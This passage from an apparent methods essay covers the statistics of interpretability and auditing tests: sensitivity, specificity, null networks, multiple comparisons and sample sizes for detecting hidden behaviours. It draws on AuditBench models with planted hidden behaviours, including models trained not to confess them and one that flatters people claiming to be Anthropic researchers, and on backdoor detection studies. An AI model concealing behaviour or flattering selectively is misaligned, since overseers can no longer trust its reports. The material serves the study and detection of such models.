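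Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V any explanation from the model, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W carries about Y when D, V and X are already known. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance of its probability for "yes" from one half. Seeing W can't raise accuracy by more than the average amount by which W shifts that probability, and a standard inequality (Pinsker's) limits the shift in terms of the information. If W repeats what the black-box evidence already shows, the gain is zero.

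This applies to an ideal predictor. A real agent can gain from a tool that presents known information in a more convenient form, and it can also fail to use information it already has. Another of Zhong and colleagues' baselines shows the second problem. It was a simple program that found decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a vote among them. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent in the three conditions, better than the language-model baseline every time and only 0.2 points behind relevance patching when explanations were false. The program had an advantage because its design used the fact that the rule was a tree. Still, some of a tool's apparent gain may reflect a weak baseline.

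The gain also depends on what counts as a hit. Relevance patching raised accuracy by 2.2 points for rules with one field, about 6.5 points for rules with two or three, and 3.6 points for rules with four, where every method did little better than guessing. If a hit means naming the right fields, the gain in F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) is 6.1 points for one field, 14.7 for two, 23.4 for three, and 22.7 for four. The tool still found the relevant fields in the harder cases, but the agent couldn't work out the rest of the rule from them.

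### Sensitivity as a curve

Suppose ten of the invented team's planted models show the behaviour in most of their replies and the other ten show it in one reply out of fifty. The test flags all ten of the first group and six of the second. Sensitivity is 1.0 for the first group, 0.60 for the second and 0.80 overall. The overall figure would have been different if the team had trained more models of one kind.

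Engineers have the same problem when they inspect metal for cracks. They prepare specimens with known cracks of many sizes, have inspectors examine them, and fit a curve to the hits and misses, often of the form

ln[P(a) / (1 − P(a))] = α + β ln a

where P(a) is the probability of finding a crack of size a. They can then report the size of crack that the inspection finds 90 percent of the time, usually with a margin for the uncertainty of the fit. This is much more useful than a hit rate, which would go up if the laboratory made more large cracks.

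Chemists summarise a similar curve with a limit of detection. They measure blank samples, which contain none of the substance, and set a threshold that only 5 percent of blanks exceed. The limit of detection is the concentration at which only 5 percent of samples fall below the threshold. If the measurement noise is normal with the same standard deviation σ at every concentration, the threshold is 1.645σ and the limit 3.29σ above the average blank. The limit therefore accounts for both false alarms and misses, and computing it requires blanks. AuditBench has no audited blanks, so its hit rates can't be turned into limits of detection.

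For an interpretability test, the horizontal axis could be how often a behaviour appears, how narrow its trigger is, or how strongly a feature affects the output. Sheshadri and colleagues measured one kind of strength by putting each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and recording how often it appeared. One could plot the hit rate against that frequency. But scenarios designed to trigger a behaviour can't show how rare the trigger is. One AuditBench behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, appears only when the user claims to be one, and the investigator rarely found it through chat alone.

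The measurements also need to include weak behaviours, because a planted behaviour may barely appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models, using criteria the researchers fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and the 95 percent interval for its increase over the unmodified Qwen3-14B lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If a test misses the behaviour in one of the other six, it is hard to tell whether the test or the planting failed.

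In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built something close to a detection curve for activation steering. They tested whether a steering vector changes a model's behaviour more than comparison vectors that disturb unrelated text by the same amount. To find how strong an effect had to be for the test to detect it, they made vectors with known alignment to the direction that most increases the behaviour score, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. They tried seven levels from 0.02 to 0.20, with four vectors at each. A level counted as detected if at least three of the four beat the 95th percentile of each of three families of comparison vectors.

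Only the 0.20 level passed, although the measured effect at 0.15 was 3.94, nearly as large as the 4.27 at 0.20. The 0.15 level failed because of one comparison family, which Luo and colleagues had built from the same data as the real vector by randomly flipping the signs of individual examples. A quarter of these vectors still pointed largely the same way as the real one. When they instead required a vector to beat all 320 purely random directions, the detection limit fell to between 0.05 and 0.07. The real vector had an alignment of 0.154, below the first limit and above the second. A report that gives a detection limit should therefore also give the rule for what counts as a hit.

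### Common and rare features

Some features inside a network are active far more often than others, so a sparse autoencoder's sensitivity depends heavily on whether one counts features or activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct settings, 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, which nobody would know for a real model.

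They compared two scores. One is explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction quality:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and E is an average over samples. The other measure is recovery, the cosine between each true direction and the nearest direction in the autoencoder. It is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

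In the first experiment, every feature was active equally often. Three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 directions to within a cosine similarity of 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each activation, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the features, but the other three designs produced similar-looking reconstructions from the wrong directions.

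In the second experiment, as in real models, some features were much more common than others. The most frequent appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. Explained variance was 71 percent for all four designs. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Training minimises the average reconstruction error, and a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations contributes almost nothing to that average.

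Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 7 to 9 percent of features account for roughly 50 to 60 percent of all feature occurrences. The same autoencoder could therefore have a sensitivity of about 8 percent per feature and more than 50 percent per occurrence. The per-occurrence figure may be fine for describing what a model usually does, but the per-feature figure is more relevant to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour. Even the per-feature figure is too optimistic if that behaviour is in the rare part of the distribution.

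Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got better results on SynthSAEBench, where their best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting when a feature was active. Their setting is less crowded, with about 34 features active in 768 dimensions instead of 20 in 100. They also score each of the autoencoder's entries against the feature it matches best and average over the entries, so a feature that no entry matches doesn't lower the score. Probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better, although an autoencoder has to work without those labels.

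Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same mismatch between reconstruction and recovery. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train the first part of the list of entries to reconstruct the activation without the rest, had the best recovery despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose entries one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. They had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When the same features were represented in fewer dimensions, so their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

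### Scores that stand in for recovery

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by proxy scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested four of these scores on Gemma-2-2B by comparing ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. The "frozen decoder" version keeps the directions at their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder learns. The "frozen encoder" version keeps the weights that decide when an entry responds random. The "soft-frozen" version lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

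The soft-frozen autoencoders nearly matched the ordinary ones. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe what activates an entry, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing (classifying texts using only one or a few entries), and 0.73 against 0.72 on using entries to edit facts.

How damaging this is depends on how random the soft-frozen version is. A cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning, because it allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it started perpendicular to. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on explained variance (about 0.6) and on editing facts. On sparse probing, though, even a frozen decoder matched the ordinary autoencoder at one setting, with 0.70 for both. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept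 by chance.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin computed proxy scores for 35 synthetic autoencoders whose true recovery he could measure. Sparse probing did best. With 16 entries, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.87 for combinations of features and 0.49 for single features. Targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing the entries for one class damages only that class's classifier, had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting entries removes a classifier's bias. Its correlation was 0.65 at its standard setting, but the score ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 entries instead of 10, the correlation became −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

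A score can put trained autoencoders in roughly the right order and still rate a partly random one almost as highly, so Chanin's support for sparse probing may be compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' result. Sparse probing also has a ceiling effect. With 16 entries, nearly every trained autoencoder in Chanin's study classified single features with over 99 percent accuracy, although their true recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

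A proxy score can be precise and still be a poor measure of recovery. Chanin also trained four similar variants of one design on a real model, three times each, and found that only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which the synthetic experiments had shown to be a poor guide to recovery. A proxy score that has passed this kind of check can support a claim about which autoencoder is better, but it can't be converted into a sensitivity because it doesn't count the features the autoencoder missed.

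### Hit rules tuned on the cases they score

A sensitivity estimate can also be too high because researchers adjusted the hit rule after seeing which cases it missed. Early in their project, Luo and colleagues tried a detection rule on 24 constructed cases, 18 with an effect to find and 6 without. It found 6 of the 18. They revised the rule and tried it again on the same 24 cases, and this time it found all 18 effects and flagged none of the 6 cases without one. They report both results, so readers can tell that 18 out of 18 shows that a rule can fit these cases and is not an ordinary estimate of sensitivity.

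The second rule may well be good, but it needs to be tested, without further changes, on cases that played no part in the revision. If it found all 18 of 18 new, independent cases of the same kind, we could say with 95 percent confidence that its sensitivity is above about 0.85. The original 18 cases can't support such a bound because they were used to revise the rule.

Tuning can inflate the reported sensitivity even when every version of the test is equally good. Suppose the invented team tries ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 0.80, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one version flags 18 or more of the 20 planted models is about 90 percent, so a team that reports only its best version will probably report a sensitivity of 0.90 or higher. Real versions of a test make many of the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

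Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on their methods, using only the car-purchase models without explanation training. On those models, the agent's final version beat relevance patching by 2.0 points in accuracy and 4.9 in naming the right fields. On held-out models for other kinds of decision, the gains were 1.4 and 3.0 points. The gains were smaller on the held-out models, as one would expect, but the differences are within the margin of error.

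Sheshadri and colleagues also did some tuning of AuditBench's white-box tools. They chose steering strengths and filter thresholds using 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviours, and included those 12 in the overall hit rates. All 12 had been trained with SFT not to confess, and the white-box tools helped on average only on SFT models. Tuning could explain part of that pattern, although KTO models were harder for the black-box tools as well. The 32 models with the other eight behaviours would make a cleaner test set. Leaving out only the 12 models wouldn't be enough, because settings chosen to reveal their six behaviours could also help on the remaining models with those behaviours.

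## Specificity: what the test reports when there is nothing to find

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into small blocks called voxels and looked for voxels whose signal during the photographs differed from their signal during rest, with a p-value below 0.001. Their paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column.

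A typical human scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them will pass that threshold by chance even if none is active. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even with an error limit as lenient as 0.25.

The salmon is a useful control because nobody thinks it was judging emotions. Controls in interpretability are less certain, but researchers can get closer to that certainty with a null network, which is a network they have altered (for example, by randomising its weights) so that it can't contain the structure they are looking for.

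*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages (their main directions of variation) correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A linear probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences that weren't in its training data.

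The correlations are the same kind of error as the salmon's active voxels, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers. Words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" therefore produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with which label. It is correct to report that the activations carry information about sentiment, but reporting that the network has learned to represent sentiment would be a false alarm.

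### The null-network test

Comparing the probe with random guessing can't distinguish these two claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing it with probes trained on null networks:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the probe's accuracy, and compute it for the real network.
2. Make B null networks, rerun the whole method on each and compute the same statistic.
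3. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a researcher makes 99 null networks and 2 of them score at least as high as the real one. Then p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the real network were no different from the null networks, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it would rank in the top three with probability 0.03. The added 1 counts the real network. Without it, a researcher whose null networks all scored lower would report p = 0, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. With B null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

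Step 2 has to include every choice the researcher made. If they tried twelve layers and reported the best, they should also try twelve layers on each null network and keep the best. Otherwise the real network has twelve chances at a high score, compared with one for each null network.

The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 null networks for each. For film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random BERTs. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third probe used activations from Pythia-160m, a small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and had random weights in the layers above. A probe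 on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location, and a probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38 percent. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the null networks at first and clearly better by the end.

The sentiment result shows that high accuracy on this task is weak evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks, and a harder task, in which single words reveal less about the sentiment, might have distinguished BERT from those networks.

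### Which question each null answers

A researcher can randomise many things, and each gives a different comparison. Some of the options below are not strictly null networks, because they randomise something other than the network.

| What the researcher changes | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Training contributed to the result |
| All the layers, but not the embeddings | The result goes beyond what the embeddings already contain |
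| One block of layers | The trained weights in that block contribute |
| The orientation of the activations, by a random rotation | Particular neurons or directions matter |
| The amount of training, by using an earlier copy of the model | The structure became stronger later in training |
| The labels | The activations are associated with the labels |
| The edges in a circuit | This circuit does better than others in the same network |

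A null is useless if the change it makes can't affect the method's result. For example, an ordinary linear probe can undo a rotation by rotating its own weights, so it will score the same on rotated activations whether the original result was good or bad. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders are a different kind of check, because they randomise part of the tool and leave the network unchanged.

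Beating a random network is also weak evidence for an explanation. It shows that training affected the score, but a wrong explanation of a trained network can do that too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits against random circuits and stricter standards. The stricter tests checked whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it removes all information about the task, and whether every edge in it is necessary. Two circuits that researchers had written into a network by hand passed all three tests. The IOI circuit passed none, although the paper found that the circuits from trained models were far from random subnetworks.

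An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why several explanations can pass the same test. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as do a circuit with only B and a circuit with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, which are interchangeable, but interventions rule out both single-node circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way.

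The paper calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and treats it as the deepest of four failure modes. The most familiar of the others is estimation error, which includes results that change with the random seed or the dataset, and multiple tests run without correction. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a few important neurons but the network spreads the computation over thousands. The fourth is a mismatch between the claim and the quantity measured, as with the sentiment probe.

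Null networks help most with mismatched claims, and ordinary statistics help most with estimation error. Neither helps choose between circuits A and B in the example, because more data of the same kind would fit both equally well.

### Testing thousands of features

If a researcher tests each of a sparse autoencoder's 16,384 features for a link to some behaviour at the 5 percent level, and none is related to it, about 819 will still pass (16,384 × 0.05). The same problem arises with fewer tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which examines a way of scoring how much each feature contributes to an output, found two results with p < 0.05 in more than 30 uncorrected tests. About that many would pass if there were nothing to find, so the paper reports corrected counts instead.

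The strictest common remedy controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. This is awkward to combine with the null-network test, which would need at least 327,679 null networks to produce a p-value that small.

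A solution that takes less computation is to test only the largest score. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a search for the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts. The largest difference was 31.55. The researchers shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so the formula above gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005. Since each shuffle repeats the whole search, the comparison accounts for the number of features.

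Correcting for multiple comparisons limits false positives due to chance, but not those due to a real correlation with the wrong cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for autoencoder features that differed between GPT-2's successes and failures on 300 IOI prompts. Of 24,576 features, 146 remained significant after a correction that controls the family-wise error rate. The one that differed most was labeled "cryptographic keys". It fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object but on only 19 of the other 255.

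When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the encryption feature from the activations, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. This is evidence against the idea that confusion about encryption was disrupting the task, since the feature was apparently not causing the failures by itself. They also repeated the analysis with five random seeds, and the feature ranked first only once. This is weaker evidence, because the ten leading features in the original analysis had nearly equal scores.

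### False discovery rates and knockoffs

Someone who wants a list of promising features may accept a few false ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false features among those selected, counted as zero if none are selected. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, looks for a p-value threshold at which the expected number of false alarms is a small enough fraction of the list. If 200 of 16,384 features have p-values below 0.00122, we would expect at most about 20 to be false alarms, so the researcher can report all 200 at an FDR of 10 percent.

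This requires valid p-values, which can be hard to get when features are correlated and the question is what each one adds to the rest. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) avoid p-values by comparing each feature with an artificial copy called a knockoff. They call a feature null if it provides no further information about the label once all the other features are known. The researcher makes the knockoffs without looking at the labels, and swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. A null feature is then equally likely to look more or less important than its knockoff.

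Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. From 32,768 features, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. He then trained one classifier to predict sentiment from these 512 and their knockoffs, and computed for each feature j

Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

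For a null feature, a score of −0.2 is as likely as +0.2. The number of features with scores of −t or lower is therefore an estimate of how many null features have scores of t or higher. The procedure selects every feature with a score of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

Here t was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or lower.

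The guarantee that the FDR is at most 10 percent holds only if the sentences are independent draws from one population and the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features exactly. Enkhbayar estimated the covariances from the data and generated the knockoffs as if the features were normally distributed, but autoencoder features are not. One of the ten strongest selections was active only 5.2 percent of the time, while a normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but says in the introduction that the method makes no assumption of normality.

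Barber, Candès and Samworth proved in *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) that the possible increase in the FDR is proportional to the error in estimating each feature's distribution given the others. Knockoffs can therefore work well with a good approximation, as they do in some genetic studies. But Barber and colleagues point to cases where matching only the means and covariances fails because the true distribution has heavy tails. One could check the autoencoder case by generating artificial labels from a few chosen features and counting how many others the procedure selects.

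Even an exact guarantee would support less than the paper claims. An FDR of 10 percent is an average over repetitions of the study, so more than 10 percent of these 129 features could be false. It also doesn't show that the 383 rejected features are noise, since a test can miss real features and a feature that duplicates another may count as null. The labels describe the sentences, not what the model does with them, so even a BERT with random weights would probably yield some "real" sentiment features by this method.

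Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, no statistic computed only from observed activations and outputs determines what will happen when someone changes a feature. Two networks can have the same activations on all ordinary text but respond differently when an intervention pushes those activations to values that ordinary text doesn't produce. In one case, which they selected afterwards as an illustration, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

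Guo and colleagues also used probes to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. When removal had some effect, the probes got the direction right in only 17 to 35 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 percent for predictions from the network's gradients. The probes may have done worse than a coin flip partly because they read only the last token, so they predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

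### When defensible choices give different answers

Correcting for 16,384 features doesn't account for the other analyses a researcher could have run. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these matter for circuit discovery. Mahale started from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a company includes a circuit in this documentation, a second competent analyst using the same tool should reach a compatible conclusion.

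Mahale ran circuit discovery for the IOI task on GPT-2 small with many combinations of seven choices: how to score edges, how to remove them, what to replace them with, how to measure the circuit's performance, how large the circuit should be, how to word the prompts, and which random seed to use. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement, such as "the behaviour depends mostly on early layers and is widely distributed." Mahale committed to the analysis plan and success criteria before the main run.

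The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations produce different statements. If N combinations produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c,

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The flip rate was 73.2 percent, above the preregistered threshold of 20 percent. Ignoring size, 47.9 percent of the combinations attributed the behaviour to early layers, 43.6 percent to late layers and 8.5 percent to middle layers. If only one of these answers is right, more than half of the combinations were wrong.

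Some of the disagreement comes from circuit size, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell sharply, to 27.1 percent. This is arguably the fairer number for judging where in the network the behaviour happens, but it is still above the threshold. Fixing the performance measure left the full flip rate at 59.4 percent, and fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

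A comparison with a random baseline can mislead when it pools circuits of different sizes. Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones and converted them into statements in the same way. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones had a flip rate of 27.5 percent and the random ones 42.3 percent. The overall rates misleadingly suggest that circuit discovery is less consistent than chance. The random circuits had the lower overall rate, 67.7 percent, because those with 1,000 or more edges touch every part of the network and so all produce the same statement.

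*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raises the possible objection that different circuits may carry out the same computation, in which case the statements would vary even though the circuits were interchangeable. Mahale therefore checked which examples each circuit got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, but nearly all of that agreement would be expected from their accuracies alone, so the circuits were not interchangeable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

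The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run the preregistered replication on Pythia-160m. One of the seven ways of scoring edges crashed every time. Of the 15,840 combinations that remained, 52.3 percent produced no circuit that met the size rule. One performance measure kept nearly all of its combinations while another lost 78 percent, so the first accounts for about half of the results. The flip rate gives every surviving combination equal weight, although analysts probably favour a few standard ones. The rate measures disagreement across this particular grid and can't be converted into a specificity.

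### Three false-alarm rates

A paper that reports a false-alarm rate of 5 percent may be counting any of several things.

| Rate | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per null network | The share of null networks in which the test reports a finding | 5 of 100, if a finding means p ≤ 0.05 |
| Per feature | The share of unrelated features that the test flags within a network | 819 of 16,384 |
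| Per clean control | The share of ordinary trained models with nothing planted that the test flags | 2 of 30 in the invented study |

These rates can differ greatly for the same test. If the test flags 5 percent of unrelated features and a hit means at least one flagged feature, almost every null network will produce a hit. The FDR differs from both rates because its denominator is the number of flagged features. If 13 of the 129 selected sentiment features were false and the procedure missed no real ones, the FDR would be about 10 percent, but the false-alarm rate per feature would be 13 out of 396 unrelated features, or 3.3 percent.

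*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports "false-positive rates on clean models" of 5.2 to 7.6 percent. The defence checks each prompt for a trigger that switches on a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour. The rates are the shares of clean prompts it wrongly flags, not of clean models. If a team flagged a model whenever the defence detected a trigger in any of 50 prompts, it would flag a clean model about 93 percent of the time even at the 5.2 percent rate, assuming the prompts are independent.

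Only the rate per clean control estimates the specificity needed for deciding whether a whole model has a hidden behaviour. A random network certainly has no hidden behaviour, but it is an unrealistic control, since a test could easily report nothing on random weights and still raise false alarms on ordinary fine-tuned models. Models with a different planted behaviour can be a useful compromise. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that puts into words how fine-tuning changed a model's activations, and tests it on models trained for particular words. For one base model, the word "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions of models trained for other words. The tool's high hit rate on the "book" model was therefore partly due to its tendency to mention books whatever the training word.

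The false-alarm rate per clean control also depends on how the developers trained the controls. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test for backdoors in the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The researchers set the threshold at the highest score in a group of clean models, and the test had no false alarms on other clean models trained in the same way. When they trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two scored 5 and 6 percent above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes reduced the false alarms from 2 of 6 clean models to 0 of 6 without losing any detections. But the researchers introduced the rescaling to fix those two errors, so the 0 of 6 is not an independent estimate. Also, for one of the other base models, the threshold depended on a single clean model.

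## How many known cases a claim needs

After rescaling, the backdoor test raised no false alarms on 6 clean models. A test that flags a fifth of all clean models would also raise none about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶), so 6 models are too few to distinguish a precise test from a poor one. The invented team used more cases, but if it trained another 20 models and assembled another 30 controls of the same kind, it would probably not get exactly 0.80 and 0.933 again.

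### Intervals for the two numbers

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 percent of repeated studies. The best-known version, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of cases. It works badly here, giving a range of 0.84 to 1.02 for the team's specificity, which cannot exceed 1. If the test had flagged all 20 planted models, the interval for its sensitivity would have had zero width.

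Larger samples don't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval captures the true value. With 100 cases, it does so 95.2 percent of the time if the true share is 0.106 but only 91.1 percent of the time if the true share is 0.107. For 40 cases or fewer they recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the very similar Wilson interval. For x hits in n cases, the Wilson interval is

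(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. It contains every value p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is the one that would apply if p were the true value. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on small AI evaluations with yes-or-no outcomes and also favoured Wilson and Jeffreys.

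The "exact" interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the detection rate at which x or more hits would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer hits would. It contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, and often much more, so it is wider than necessary.

| | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
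| Sensitivity, 16 of 20 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| Specificity, 28 of 30 | 0.84 to 1.02 | 0.79 to 0.98 | 0.78 to 0.99 |

The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 2 to 21 percent. At those rates, a company that screened 100 clean models would have about 2 to 21 needless investigations.

### When the test makes no mistakes

A perfect score also leaves room for error. If a test's error rate is e, the probability of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest error rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

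e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication, for samples of more than 30. A test with no false alarms on 300 clean controls could still have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The approximation is too rough for the 6 clean models in the backdoor study, where the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39 percent.

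Engineers who inspect metal for cracks use the same calculation to decide when a method is good enough. According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), NASA requires inspections of critical parts of crewed spacecraft to have a 90 percent probability of detection, demonstrated with 95 percent confidence. One accepted way to demonstrate this is to find 29 cracks out of 29. An inspector with exactly a 90 percent chance of finding each crack has a 4.7 percent chance of finding all 29 (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2 percent, just over the 5 percent that 95 percent confidence allows.

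An inspector can miss some cases and still pass if the test includes more of them. The DTD Handbook's *POD Analysis*, a guide for aircraft engineers, permits one miss in 46 cases, two in 61 and five in 103. These limits apply only if the engineers choose the sample size in advance. If they start with 29 cases and add 17 more after one miss, an inspector with a true detection rate of 90 percent has about a 7 percent chance of passing at one stage or the other.

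The handbook lists several objections to the 29-crack method. A good inspector can easily fail it, since someone who finds 97.6 percent of cracks has only an even chance of finding all 29. A pass also applies to only one size of crack, so engineers now prefer the detection curves described earlier.

None of this limits false alarms. For yes-or-no inspections, the DTD Handbook's *Sample Size Requirements* recommends at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones. By that standard, the invented team needs at least 40 controls for its 20 planted models, but it has 30.

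### Planning the number of cases

The 20 planted models gave the team only a 41 percent chance of showing that its test's sensitivity exceeds 0.60, assuming a true sensitivity of 0.80. To plan a better study, the team can choose the study power it wants and solve for the number of cases:

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the sensitivity the team hopes to rule out and p₁ is the one it expects. For a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, so

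n = [1.645 × 0.490 + 0.842 × 0.400]² / 0.20² = 32.6

The team needs 33 planted models. The formula is an approximation, but an exact calculation gives the same result. With 33 models, 25 hits would be enough to reject a sensitivity of 0.60, and a test with a true sensitivity of 0.80 gets at least that many 80 percent of the time. Smaller differences require many more planted models, about 119 to distinguish 0.80 from 0.70.

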